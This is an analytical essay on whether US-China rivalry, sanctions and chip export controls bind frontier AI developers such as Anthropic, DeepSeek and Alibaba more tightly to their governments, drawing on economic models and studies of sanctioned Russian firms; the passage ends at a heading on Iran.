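# Does outside pressure pull frontier AI developers under closer state control?

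## What counts as outside pressure, and what counts as state control?

In May 2026, Chinese government agencies were requiring leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to seek official approval before any trip abroad, Bloomberg Law reported in *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on two new models from the American company Anthropic and barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from accessing them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

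Both measures applied to frontier AI developers, the companies and institutes that train AI models at or near the limit of current ability. In each case, the developer's own government tightened its control amid a rivalry in which the United States and China each restrict what the other's companies can buy, sell or learn. That rivalry may be pushing developers under closer state control. Testing this idea requires distinguishing between kinds of "pressure" and kinds of "control", because a developer can face one kind without the others.

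The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The main Chinese ones are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax. None of these companies is state-owned. Two chip suppliers, Nvidia and Huawei, matter almost as much. Developers in both countries want processors from Nvidia, which is American, and Huawei's Ascend processors are the best-known Chinese substitute.

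### Pressure

Outside pressure here means restrictions by a foreign government, or competition from a foreign rival, that threaten a developer or its country's position. The sender is the state that imposes a sanction, and the target is the state or firm it falls on.

A sanction can target a single firm, and Huawei is the standard example. The US Commerce Department stopped it from receiving American goods, then extended the ban to certain foreign goods made with American tools or software. Nearly every chip factory in the world uses such tools, so Huawei lost its supply of advanced chips and fell from second to ninth place among smartphone makers, according to *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2023), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS. Sanctions like these are useful to researchers, who can compare the sanctioned firms with similar firms in the same country that were not sanctioned.

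A restriction on an input, by contrast, falls on everyone in the country who needs it, whatever they have done. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (quoted in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, 2025). According to the same article, the US Commerce Secretary told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, whereas China had reportedly imported around a million Nvidia chips legally the year before, all weakened by Nvidia for the Chinese market. An input restriction therefore leaves no unaffected group of Chinese developers for comparison, though some depend on the scarce chips more than others.

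Competition can create outside pressure without any official act. A rival's better model, or a rival's offer to buy a company and its engineers, can alarm a government just as a sanction can. Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China and based in Singapore, was an ordinary commercial deal, but in April 2026 Chinese officials demanded that Meta unwind it (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). Competition is also the hardest kind of pressure to study. It has no starting date and affects everyone, so almost any government measure can look like a response to it.

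Outside pressure can affect both Chinese and American developers. Chinese developers lose chips, customers or investors under American controls, and may turn to Beijing for replacements. China also imposes sanctions, but they have mostly fallen on companies other than American AI developers. According to Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* (2026), on 22 June 2026 China cut 10 American entities off from Chinese goods with military uses and barred state buyers from the products of 46 American companies. The targets were mainly defence contractors and rare-earth firms. Outside pressure on American developers is therefore nearly all competition, and any tightening of state control comes from Washington, which may regard their models as assets to keep from a rival.

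That makes the sender's side the more doubtful half of the argument. A government can have its own reasons for a measure and mention a foreign rival because doing so helps its case. Anthropic says the official letter in the June case cited national security without giving details. The company believed officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. Officials could have that worry without having a foreign rival in mind.

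### Support and control

State support is what a government gives a firm, such as subsidies, contracts, loans, computing power or protection. State control is a government's power to decide what a firm builds, releases, sells or studies, whom it employs, or which employees may travel. Several forms of involvement fall between the two, and each leaves evidence that outsiders can, at least in principle, look for.

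| Form of involvement | What it consists of | An observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Grants, cheap loans, computing power, protection from foreign sanctions | Government grants in the company's accounts |
| Dependence on state purchases | Sales to ministries, armed forces or state-owned firms that the developer could not easily replace | Share of revenue from government customers |
| Permission | Official approval before a model goes out or an employee goes abroad | A licence, registration or travel approval |
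| Direction of research | Officials choose which projects start, stop or stay secret | An order or contract that names a project |
| Ownership | The state holds shares or appoints directors | The share register and the list of directors |

Permission and direction count as control because an official makes or blocks the decision. Support, purchases and ownership are better thought of as leverage, because they give a government something to threaten developers with, whether or not it does so.

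A firm can have a lot of control and very little support. During the June order Anthropic was on a Pentagon blacklist that deemed it too dangerous for the government's own use, and under a Commerce Department licence requirement that deemed its models too dangerous for foreigners, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out. The company had lost its military customer and, for the moment, the freedom to sell its newest products. (The Commerce Department lifted the restriction on 30 June, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.)

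Generous state support can also come with little central control. In China, local governments have for decades given private firms protection and favours through what economists call "special deals". *Party Capital* (Arterburn 2021), a study of how the Chinese party-state deals with business, cites research that likens these arrangements to collusion. The local official and the company owner are partners, and the central government may get little say over what the company does. Counting subsidies as control would therefore misclassify such firms.

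Ownership is a similarly misleading measure of state control. Ant Group, the payments company that Jack Ma founded, was private, yet Xi Jinping was able to block its stock-market listing in November 2020 without the state holding a controlling stake. The listing would have been the largest in the world. Arterburn notes that Ma had told regulators they could take any of Ant's platforms the country needed, but Xi blocked the listing anyway.

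Arterburn concludes that China's party-state cannot control every company, but that it has many legal and extralegal ways to bring one into line when it wants to. This makes control hard to measure, because the signs in the table mostly show power that a government has used. Unused power leaves fewer traces, and a developer that expects an order may comply before receiving one. More visible orders could therefore mean that the state has grown stronger, or only that it has begun to use power it already had.

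Permission can also be quite narrow. In October 2026 DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a registration for releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas, days after Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). An account with ties to the state broadcaster said the proposed controls would cover transferring a model itself and installing it on foreign servers, but not foreign users' access to the same model through an app or website. Describing a developer as "closer to the state" is therefore too loose without specifying which decision the state has taken over.

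### The legal tools

Most of the American tools that bear on Chinese firms are lists. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may supply specified American goods, software or technology without a licence. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments decide together who goes on it, and CNAS counted 603 Chinese names in early 2023. A company on the Treasury's list of "specially designated nationals", usually called the SDN list, can no longer deal with Americans. It also loses much of its foreign business, because most international trade uses the dollar.

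Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law created another list, of companies that the Pentagon links to China's military. For years the list did little more than damage reputations, but Congress later added restrictions. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign or renew contracts with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy their products through other suppliers either. The Pentagon named Alibaba and Baidu in an update on 8 June 2026. Neither depends on Pentagon orders, so the direct loss is small, but Geopolitechs argues that foreign partners often drop a listed company without checking whether the law requires it.

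An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad. Applicants should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial" but have a real chance of approval under "case-by-case review". American law also counts the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which is how an export order could apply to Anthropic's own staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. The licence is the only tool here that can count as both outside pressure, when applied to a Chinese buyer, and state control, when applied to an American developer with a model to release.

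Two other American tools apply mainly within the United States. A supply-chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it lets an agency exclude the supplier's products. Congress wrote the power with sabotage by foreign adversaries in mind, but *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) notes that the Pentagon has applied it to Anthropic. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them first. It also lets officials demand information from industry, and President Biden used that power in 2023 to order developers to report on their largest training runs.

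Several of China's tools of state control operate inside companies. Communist Party rules call for a party organisation in any workplace with three or more party members, including private firms. The party appoints the top managers of large state-owned enterprises. In a private company, the party committee's role may range from organising study sessions to weighing in on business decisions, and outsiders seldom know which. Arterburn counts such committees among the party-state's extralegal means of overseeing companies.

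State minority shares, or "golden shares", are a more formal device. A state fund buys a small stake, often about 1%, in an important subsidiary and receives rights far greater than its investment would justify, such as a board seat. ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary has had such a shareholder since 2021. These stakes are hard to find because the largest Chinese conglomerates contain so many companies. The top 100 had an average of 500 companies each in 1995 and more than 15,000 by 2015, according to figures Arterburn takes from Bai, Hsieh and Song. Arterburn is unsure what one can infer about national security from a small state stake somewhere in such a structure.

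### American chip controls since 2022

The restriction that Chinese developers complain of most began in October 2022, when Washington cut China off from the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rules restricted chips partly by how fast they exchanged data with other chips, with a limit of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China to stay below that limit, and in 2023 the Commerce Department restricted those too, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. More restrictions followed in December 2024 and March 2025, and the March round targeted dozens of named Chinese entities, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. In January 2026 the Commerce Department eased its policy on Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older chip. It began reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming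 they would be denied, on conditions that included testing in the United States, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explained. In May BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issues the licences, reminded exporters that advanced chips for a Chinese-headquartered company need a licence anywhere in the world. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them and gave no reason, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Since 19 November a new rule has also restricted the renting of chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going into any data centre, in any country, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese-headquartered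 companies, and adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The rule is provisional, and public comments are open until 19 January 2027.

Beijing has also begun to ration the same chips. In August 2026 the Chinese authorities let the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent under case-by-case import licences. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's American-licensed allowance, which may run to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China. To bring an H200 into the mainland that summer, a Chinese developer needed an American licence for the sale and a Chinese licence for the import.

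## Why might pressure from abroad bind a firm to its own government?

A firm will accept its government's conditions as long as refusing them, or leaving the country, would leave it worse off. Pressure from abroad can make the firm need help that only the state will give, or it can give the firm new reasons to leave. Most of the research on this concerns banks, manufacturers and telecoms companies, so applying it to frontier AI developers takes some care.

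### Shielding and replacement

Shielding means using government resources to protect chosen firms from foreign sanctions. In April 2014, about a month after Western governments began imposing sanctions over Crimea, the Russian government gave the sanctioned Bank Rossiya the sole contract to service the country's $36 billion wholesale electricity market. VTB, another sanctioned bank, asked for $5.4 billion in state capital to offset its losses. *The Sword and the Shield* (Ahn and Ludema, 2017) describes both cases and models when a government will shield a firm.

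In the model, a sanction cuts a firm off from some imported inputs and so raises its costs. The firm sells partly to private customers and partly to its government, which cares about some firms' products more than others. The government makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer that fixes how much the firm must supply and what it will receive:

*payment = profit from refusing − profit from private sales + fixed costs + cost of filling the state's order*

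"Profit from refusing" is what the firm could expect to earn if it turned the offer down, and "profit from private sales" is profit before fixed costs. The payment covers any costs that private sales do not, so the firm always ends up with exactly what it could have expected from refusing.

A firm's payoff from refusing a state order depends on whether the state could credibly nationalise it. If the state values the firm's output highly enough, it could, and the firm would get nothing by refusing. In an invented example, the firm's income from private sales is 30, its fixed costs are 20, and the state's order costs 15 to fill. The state pays 5 and the firm breaks even. If sanctions cut the income from private sales to 18, the state pays 17 and the firm still breaks even. The state's payment fully offsets the loss from sanctions but leaves the firm no profit. A firm that the state would not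 bother to nationalise can refuse the order and live off its private customers. It keeps a profit, but sanctions reduce it.

It doesn't quite follow from the model that sanctions bind firms more tightly to the state. The shielded firm was already in the state's power, and the sanction only changes who bears the loss. Sanctions could even make a firm near the takeover threshold safer, because the state nationalises a firm only if its combined value to the state and the market exceeds the cost of taking it over, and sanctions reduce that value. The argument from shielding to closer control needs the further assumption that officials attach new conditions to the extra money.

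Ahn and Ludema found that sanctioned firms on Russia's official lists of "strategic" companies fared better than other sanctioned firms, which fits the idea that governments shield favored firms from sanctions. Showing that this help also binds a firm to its government needs different evidence, such as a loan or contract that arrived after a sanction and came with a board seat, a research order or a limit on whom the firm could sell to. If firms that received no help took on the same obligations at the same time, shielding would not explain them.

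Some governments that impose sanctions want the target government to protect the sanctioned firms, because protection shifts the cost onto the government whose policy they hope to change. In an earlier draft of their paper, Ahn and Ludema report that former senior American officials confirmed to them that Washington had deliberately picked firms that Moscow both could and would protect. A government with this aim can tolerate sanctioned firms becoming more dependent on their own state.

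Outside pressure can tie a developer to its government even if nobody sets out to protect the firm, because the state may replace what the firm loses. A developer that loses foreign customers may sell to ministries, one that loses foreign investors may turn to a state fund, and one that cannot buy Nvidia's chips may need time at a state-backed computing centre. Each substitute gives the state more leverage over the developer. If this is happening, the state's share of a developer's revenue, capital or computing power should rise after a restriction, with the largest increases at developers that had relied most on what they lost.

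A firm's own engineers, and not only the state, can replace some of what it loses to foreign pressure. DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models on the H800, one of Nvidia's weakened chips for China. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats this as innovation under constraint, with models that need less computing power and better-optimised software making up for weaker hardware. How far DeepSeek can keep doing this is less clear, now that American rules cover the H800 too.

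### The security dilemma

Shielding and replacement both begin after a restriction has been imposed. In *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash*, Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai (2022) adapt the security dilemma, an idea from the study of war, to explain why foreign governments started restricting Chinese firms in the first place. In a security dilemma, one state arms to protect itself, its neighbours cannot tell whether it means to attack, and they arm too, which leaves everyone less safe.

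Pearson and colleagues describe a version in which companies take the place of weapons. When a government draws its firms into security work, rival governments can no longer tell the firms from the state, so they restrict them. The first government then concludes that it cannot rely on foreign markets or technology, and pulls its firms closer still.

On their account, China moved first, more out of fear than ambition. The shift toward closer state control began around 2008, before Xi Jinping took power. Protests in Tibet and Xinjiang alarmed the leadership, and the global financial crisis exposed how much the economy depended on exports. In 2013 and 2014, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that America's National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers. Between 2014 and 2017, Beijing passed a series of laws requiring companies to help with counter-espionage, counter-terrorism and intelligence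 work. State funds bought more than 1.3 trillion renminbi of shares to stop the stock market crash of 2015, and eventually held stakes in half of all listed firms. By 2018, 73% of non-state firms had a Communist Party cell.

The foreign reaction came later. In 2015 CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign purchases of American companies, was still approving Chinese takeovers of American chip designers. In December 2016 President Obama blocked a Chinese bid for the American business of Aixtron, a German supplier of chipmaking machines, and the Treasury cited the bidder's Chinese state funding. Congress widened CFIUS's powers in 2018 to cover minority stakes in sensitive technologies, and the campaign against Huawei followed. In September 2018 Xi said that protectionism was pushing China towards self-reliance, and that this was "not a bad thing".

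If this order of events is right, much of Beijing's tightening came before American restrictions on Chinese firms and so cannot have been a response to them. But who moved first depends on the starting date chosen. A foreign government carried out the break-in at Huawei, and Pearson and colleagues themselves list the alarm it caused among the sources of the new laws. A US House committee had already recommended in 2012 that American buyers avoid Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecoms supplier. A realist would say that the conflict follows from China's rise and that no security dilemma is needed to explain it. Pearson and colleagues accept that their evidence is consistent with this, but reply that realism does not predict a conflict fought mainly over companies.

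The last step of the spiral, in which foreign restrictions bind firms more tightly to the state, is also the least documented. The article gives far more detail on what China did before the backlash, and on the backlash itself, than on what Beijing did to particular firms afterwards. A convincing test would check whether control tightened soon after the restrictions, and more in the restricted industries than in others. If control tightened in all industries at the same time, domestic motives would be enough to explain it. Pearson and colleagues limit their claim to large firms in strategic or dual-use technology, a group that clearly includes frontier AI developers, and expect small domestic businesses to be affected much less.

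The spiral matters for American developers too. They face a foreign competitor but very few foreign sanctions, so shielding and replacement hardly apply to them. A government can still pull its firms closer because a rival is doing so. A State Department adviser said of the commercial threat from China's leading companies, "We're being backed into a more intrusive set of government policies." In July 2022 the Senate passed a bill with $52 billion for domestic chip production. This is support rather than control, but few Republicans would once have voted for industrial policy on that scale.

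Sometimes a foreign power directly asks a government to control its own firm. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) give the example of ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines print advanced chips, in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*. To keep those machines out of China, Washington can threaten ASML or press the Dutch government to impose export controls on it. Neither target will concede more than it would lose by refusing. Firms can be easier to pressure because each considers only its own loss and ignores how giving in weakens the position of the others.

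A foreign power may have little hold over the firm whose behaviour it wants to change, so it can put pressure on the firm's government instead. A government that fears for one industry can make concessions in another, and it has more control over its own firms than a foreign power does. In the model, the great power turns to the government when the behaviour it objects to does it a lot of harm. The government then tightens its control over the firm in response to the foreign demand. The model concerns a small economy facing a great power, so it fits the Netherlands better than the United States or China.

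### Loyalty and lobbying

A firm with foreign ties may feel it has to prove itself at home, particularly once officials hand out the contracts and chips it needs. The head of Sogou, a Chinese search engine, said of companies and the state, "We're entering an era in which we'll be fused together." He said companies that went along with the state could expect massive support, while those that wanted to go their own way would find things more painful than before.

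Pearson and colleagues, who quote him, also describe how the party collected signatures in Hong Kong in 2020. Nearly all the territory's tycoons signed a statement supporting a new national security law before Beijing had released the text. HSBC apologised because its chief executive had not signed straight away. But Beijing applied the pressure here, so the case is not evidence that foreign pressure produces such displays. Evidence of that would be an increase in pledges and party-building in firms just after a foreign government had listed them, but not in similar unlisted firms.

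Even then, a pledge is poor evidence of what a firm's managers believe. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, treat loyalty as what people do when they are powerless to do anything else. In their model, a government has taken something worth 1 from a citizen. The citizen can leave and receive *E*, put up with the loss and receive 0, or protest, which subtracts some amount from whatever the citizen then receives. The government gains an extra *L* if the citizen stays.

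Protest works only if the citizen is ready to leave (*E* > 0) and the government values the citizen's staying more than what it took (*L* > 1). If the citizen is replaced by a developer, the government may need the developer badly and still ignore its complaints because the developer has nowhere better to go. Sanctions that spoil a firm's prospects abroad lower *E*, so the firm also loses lobbying power at home.

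Lobbying is one of the ways outside pressure is supposed to change a government's policy. Targeted sanctions, for example, are meant to hurt a regime's elite supporters, giving them a reason to press for a different policy. Drezner (2011) found no systematic evidence that such sanctions get better results from the target government than broader ones do.

American companies have argued with their government over China, with limited success. The head of the semiconductor trade group warned that China accounted for about a third of the industry's revenue, and venture capitalists fought the 2018 expansion of CFIUS. Congress passed the expansion anyway, though it dropped an early provision that would have covered American investment abroad. Pearson and colleagues use this record to argue that business interests did not drive the backlash. The record also suggests that even large, rich firms may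 fail to talk their government out of a security policy.

### Hiding and decline

A firm that can quietly keep its foreign business going has less need of the state. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding economic sanctions*, point out that businesses on both sides of a sanction may disguise their trade by using subsidiaries in other countries, or divert it to new partners. A firm can also drop the connection that attracted the sanction. Ahn and Ludema note that a company caught up in sanctions through a shareholder or director can make that person sell their shares or leave the board, but a company sanctioned by name has no such remedy.

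The evidence is harder to interpret when developers hide their state ties or their customers. When a state fund disappears from a developer's list of shareholders, the developer may have loosened its tie to the government or may only have moved it somewhere foreign officials will not look. A rise in sales to Singapore could be new business or existing business under another name. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know who the final customer is and who still has a say in the firm's decisions.

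Sanctions can also leave a firm so weak that the state no longer finds it worth supporting. In the earlier draft of Ahn and Ludema's model, a firm whose private sales have collapsed survives only if the government values its output enough to support it. Harsher sanctions raise the value required, and firms below that threshold close. If this effect dominates, sanctioned firms of little strategic use should lose state business or close, while state support becomes concentrated on a few favoured firms. The average change in state ties across all sanctioned firms could then be zero, even though the survivors had become much more dependent on the state.

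### The freedom to leave

The oldest argument on this question concerns rich people who can move their money. *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman, 1978) traces it to Montesquieu, who noticed in the eighteenth century that merchants could now hold their wealth in bills of exchange and hide it or send it abroad. Rulers who could no longer seize wealth at will had to govern more wisely than they might have intended. Adam Smith likewise thought that an owner of capital, unlike a landowner, would leave a country that taxed him too harshly.

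Hirschman added that this threat to leave is weakest in the largest and most powerful countries, where owners of capital feel they have nowhere else to go and so try to influence policy instead. Nearly all frontier developers are based in such countries. They can move their engineers and model files abroad fairly easily, but not their data centres.

An invented example shows how sanctions change the value of leaving. A firm earns 100 at home and could earn 70 by relocating, so it will accept state conditions that cost it up to 30 and leave if they cost more. The table shows how that limit changes when foreign sanctions arrive and the state offers 15 in aid.

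| Situation (invented figures) | Staying yields | Leaving yields | Most the firm will tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sanctions | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Sanctions follow the firm everywhere | 60 + 15 in aid | 20 | 55 |
| Leaving escapes the sanctions | 60 + 15 in aid | 70 | 5 |
| Leaving would escape them, but the state blocks the exit | 60 + 15 in aid | 0, by closing down | 75 |

If the sanctions follow the firm abroad, it is poorer than before but will tolerate almost twice as much from its government. The aid accounts for 15 points of the 25-point increase. The sanctions account for the other 10, because they reduce the value of leaving by 50 and the value of staying by only 40. If the firm can escape the sanctions by relocating, the same aid is barely enough to keep it in the country, and without the aid it would leave. The tolerance figures are upper limits, and a state may ask for much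 less.

The same loss at home can therefore strengthen or nearly destroy a state's control over a firm, depending on how the sanctioning country designs the pressure and whether the firm is free to leave. A country that wanted to pull firms away from a rival state would let them escape sanctions by moving abroad or cutting their ties to it. American chip rules give Chinese developers little opportunity to do this, since the rules apply to any company headquartered in China, wherever its data centres are.

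A developer might get out by moving its headquarters abroad, but its home government can respond to that too. Hirschman compares two countries that were losing people in the 1950s. Ireland adopted a plan to develop its economy so that fewer people would want to leave, and East Germany built the Berlin Wall. Beijing's travel approvals for AI specialists, and its demand that Meta unwind the purchase of Manus, are closer to East Germany's response. If a developer can't leave, a better offer from abroad no longer limits what the state can ask of it.

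## What did sanctions do to firms in Russia and Iran?

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States and the European Union sanctioned some Russian companies and left their competitors alone. The United States put some of the targets on its Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list. Milder "sectoral" sanctions stopped certain banks, energy companies and arms makers from raising long-term money in the West, and some oil companies from buying drilling technology. Because only some companies were sanctioned, economists could compare them with their competitors, but they have reached opposite conclusions about which group did better.

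### Did the 2014 targets lose or gain?

Ahn and Ludema's shielding model predicts that a government will protect the firms it needs most. In a 2017 draft, they tested it on 80,902 companies between 2012 and 2016: 545 that were under sanctions or linked to a sanctioned person, 2,392 of those companies' subsidiaries worldwide, and about 78,000 others, mostly from the same countries and industries. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in affected firms with the change in similar unaffected firms. On average, a sanctioned firm lost about a quarter of its revenue, half of its assets and a third of its staff relative to its peers, and was 3 percentage points more likely to close.

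Strategic firms were the exception. Ahn and Ludema combined three government lists to identify 374 strategic firms, 40 of which were sanctioned. They estimate that those 40 lost no revenue on average, but did lose about a third of their assets and a fifth of their staff. State ownership made no measurable difference once Ahn and Ludema accounted for strategic status, which suggests that Moscow cared more about what a firm supplied than about who owned it.

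Forty firms is a small group, though, and Ahn and Ludema had only newspaper accounts of the help particular firms received. Strategic firms could have done better for other reasons, such as easier access to credit. Ahn and Ludema estimate that making up these firms' lost revenue cost the Russian government at least $13 billion.

More surprisingly, Nigmatulina (2023), in *Sanctions and Misallocation. How Sanctioned Firms Won and Russia Lost*, found that sanctioned firms' capital, revenue, wage bills and profits all rose relative to those of other firms after sanctions. She used the accounts of more than 600,000 firms in Russia from 2012 to 2020, about 930 of them sanctioned. She counted majority-owned subsidiaries as sanctioned, because American sanctions also cover any company that their targets own by half or more. She compared each sanctioned firm with others in the same narrow industry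 and year, and allowed for large and small firms growing at different rates.

The size of the gain differs between versions of Nigmatulina's paper. The 2022 version gives 35% more capital and 21% more revenue. The 2023 abstract gives 38% more capital, while the text of the same version gives 31%. Part of the confusion seems to come from reading logarithmic coefficients as percentages. The 2023 regressions produce coefficients of 0.345 for capital and 0.210 for revenue, which look like the older 35% and 21% when read that way. But a coefficient *b* on a logarithm means a change of *e*<sup>*b*</sup> − 1, so the gains are about 41% and 23%. The abstract's 38% matches the converted figure for total assets instead. Both versions show a gain, but the estimates don't support a more precise figure than "about a third more capital".

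Nigmatulina attributes the gains to government protection. Sanctioned firms won more state contracts, were more likely to receive a subsidy and had about 10% more short-term loans. Her estimate of how much their subsidies grew is very unreliable because it rests on only 12 sanctioned firms, while her evidence on contracts covers 591.

Revenue at sanctioned firms with military supply contracts rose by about 55% relative to unsanctioned firms, compared with 17% at other sanctioned firms. That comparison is partly circular because Nigmatulina counts a firm as a military supplier if it had such a contract at any time in the period. A firm that won its first military order after being sanctioned would fall into this group, and the order would raise its revenue. But sanctioned firms on the government's strategic lists also had larger gains, and that finding does not depend on counting contracts.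 The largest gains were at sanctioned firms on the strategic list of "system-forming" enterprises, whose revenue more than doubled relative to unsanctioned firms.

Another weakness is that company accounts record the value of equipment and materials rather than the quantity. If sanctions made imported machinery more expensive, a firm could report more capital without having more machines. Nigmatulina replies that higher costs alone would not explain why profits also rose.

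She disagrees with Ahn and Ludema for two reasons. Their sample includes companies outside Russia that belonged to sanctioned Russians, and some had to close after Western governments froze their assets. Their data also stop in 2016, after roughly one full year of sanctions for most targets and before much of the Russian government's help had shown up in company accounts.

Ahn and Ludema's breakdown gives the first reason some support. Firms linked to a sanctioned person lost the most revenue and assets, while firms under full blocking sanctions in their own name had no measurable loss of revenue. But firms under sectoral sanctions also lost revenue, and many of those were large companies inside Russia. Rerunning Ahn and Ludema's comparison on Russian-registered firms alone, and Nigmatulina's on the years up to 2016, would show how much each reason explains. In both studies, the firms that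 the state valued most did better than other targets, and this finding is the most relevant to ties between firms and governments.

### Was it the state or the banks?

Keerati, in *The Unintended Consequences of Financial Sanctions*, agrees that sanctioned companies fared better than others but attributes less of the difference to the Kremlin. He studied 8,596 companies operating in Russia, each with at least $50 million in assets, of which 650 were under sanctions. The sanctioned companies' assets shrank by 29% less than those of the others.

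Before 2014, only a small number of large Russian companies borrowed abroad, where interest rates were lower. Sanctions almost completely ended this borrowing, so those companies turned to Russian banks, and the extra demand pushed up interest rates at home. According to Keerati, the banks favoured big, resilient borrowers, many of them sanctioned firms, because those looked safest in a bad economy. Smaller companies that had never borrowed abroad found it harder to get credit.

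If this is right, a firm could survive sanctions without owing the government any favours. Nigmatulina objects that the state dominates Russian banking, so the banks probably supported sanctioned firms directly. Both may be describing the same loans. Yamal LNG, a gas project sanctioned through its majority owner, Novatek, sold a $2.3 billion bond to Russia's National Welfare Fund and borrowed €3.6 billion from Sberbank and Gazprombank in 2015. The next year it borrowed €9.3 billion and 9.8 billion renminbi from two Chinese state banks. A gas project with foreign partners might well have looked like a good risk to any lender. To tell whether a loan was commercial or a favour, we would need its terms or evidence that an official had asked for it, and neither study has this for its firms as a whole.

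Keerati's account also complicates the other estimates, because comparing sanctioned firms with unsanctioned ones works only if sanctions didn't affect the unsanctioned firms. If banks took credit away from small firms to lend to the targets, some of the targets' apparent gain reflects their competitors' losses. Nigmatulina partly addresses this by comparing firms sanctioned early with firms sanctioned later, and still finds that capital rose after the sanction date. Keerati's sample includes only firms with accounts for 2013 to 2016, so it probably misses firms that failed early.

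### Losing an input

The 2014 sanctions mostly took money away from firms that Western governments had picked for their closeness to the Kremlin. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments also banned the sale of thousands of products to anyone in Russia. In *Trade Sanctions* (2025), Egorov, Korovkin, Nigmatulina and a colleague traced what happened to the firms that had been buying these products.

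Thirty-five countries banned exports to Russia of goods that had made up 36% of its pre-war imports by value. Russia's direct imports of the banned goods from those countries fell by 55% relative to other imports. Countries friendlier to Moscow, such as China and Turkey, then sold Russia almost 150% more of the same products. Egorov and colleagues found that nearly all of this increase was rerouting, using Russian customs records that list both where a shipment came from and where the goods were made. About two-thirds of it was goods made in the countries that had banned them. Total imports of the banned products were still down by 27% through 2023.

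Egorov and colleagues studied the accounts of more than two million Russian companies from 2017 to 2023. They compared firms that had imported later-banned products before the war with firms that had not, controlling for industry, whether a firm traded abroad, and whether it was sanctioned by name. Revenue at the exposed firms fell by about 14%. In science and technology it fell by about 18 to 20%, the most of any broad industry group. Firms whose suppliers had relied on banned imports also lost sales, about half as much as firms that had imported the products themselves.

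The table compares these results with Nigmatulina's for the earlier sanctions, with her coefficients converted to percentages. All changes are relative to comparison firms.

| | Firms sanctioned from 2014 | Firms that relied on banned imports, from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | up 23% | down 14% |
| Value of state contracts won | up 40% | down 31% |
| Chance of supplying the state in a given year | up 5 percentage points | down 2 percentage points |

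In both cases state contracts changed more than revenue did, so the firms sanctioned from 2014 probably came to depend more on the state as a customer, while the firms that lost inputs after 2022 probably came to depend on it less. This inference is rough because the contract and revenue figures don't cover exactly the same firms. It suggests that outside pressure can strengthen or weaken a firm's ties to its government, even within one country.

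The Russian government may have helped the second group in ways that procurement records don't capture. Egorov and colleagues did not measure subsidies or loans, and wartime support may have gone through secret contracts. The second group was also much larger, at roughly 50,000 firms, and many were ordinary importers that the Kremlin had no particular reason to help. A state bank can replace a Western loan with roubles that pay the same wages, but roubles don't help a manufacturer if nobody will sell it the component it needs.

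Imports of the components that Ukrainian military intelligence considers critical for Russian weapons did not fall measurably, and may have risen. Egorov and colleagues suspect that the state gave these parts priority and arranged the smuggling. The government apparently focused on a short list of goods and left most importers to manage on their own.

Losing access to AI chips looks more like the 2022 case than the 2014 one. The restriction affects every firm that needs the chips, domestic substitutes are weak, and rerouting replaces only part of the supply. If so, chip controls should reduce what Chinese developers can produce, and state money should only partly make up for it. The Russian results also suggest that technology firms would suffer most.

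China's government could still respond as Russia's did in 2014. Russia had tens of thousands of exposed importers, whereas China has perhaps a dozen frontier developers, all known to officials. A government can shield a group that small. If it also controls the remaining supply of chips, as Beijing partly does through its import licences for Nvidia's H200, it decides which developers can train large models. Scarcity would then give the state leverage that Russia's government did not have over its banks, which could get roubles from several sources. The evidence on whether Chinese firms under American restrictions have followed either Russian pattern has to come from studies of those firms.

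### Iran's elite-owned companies

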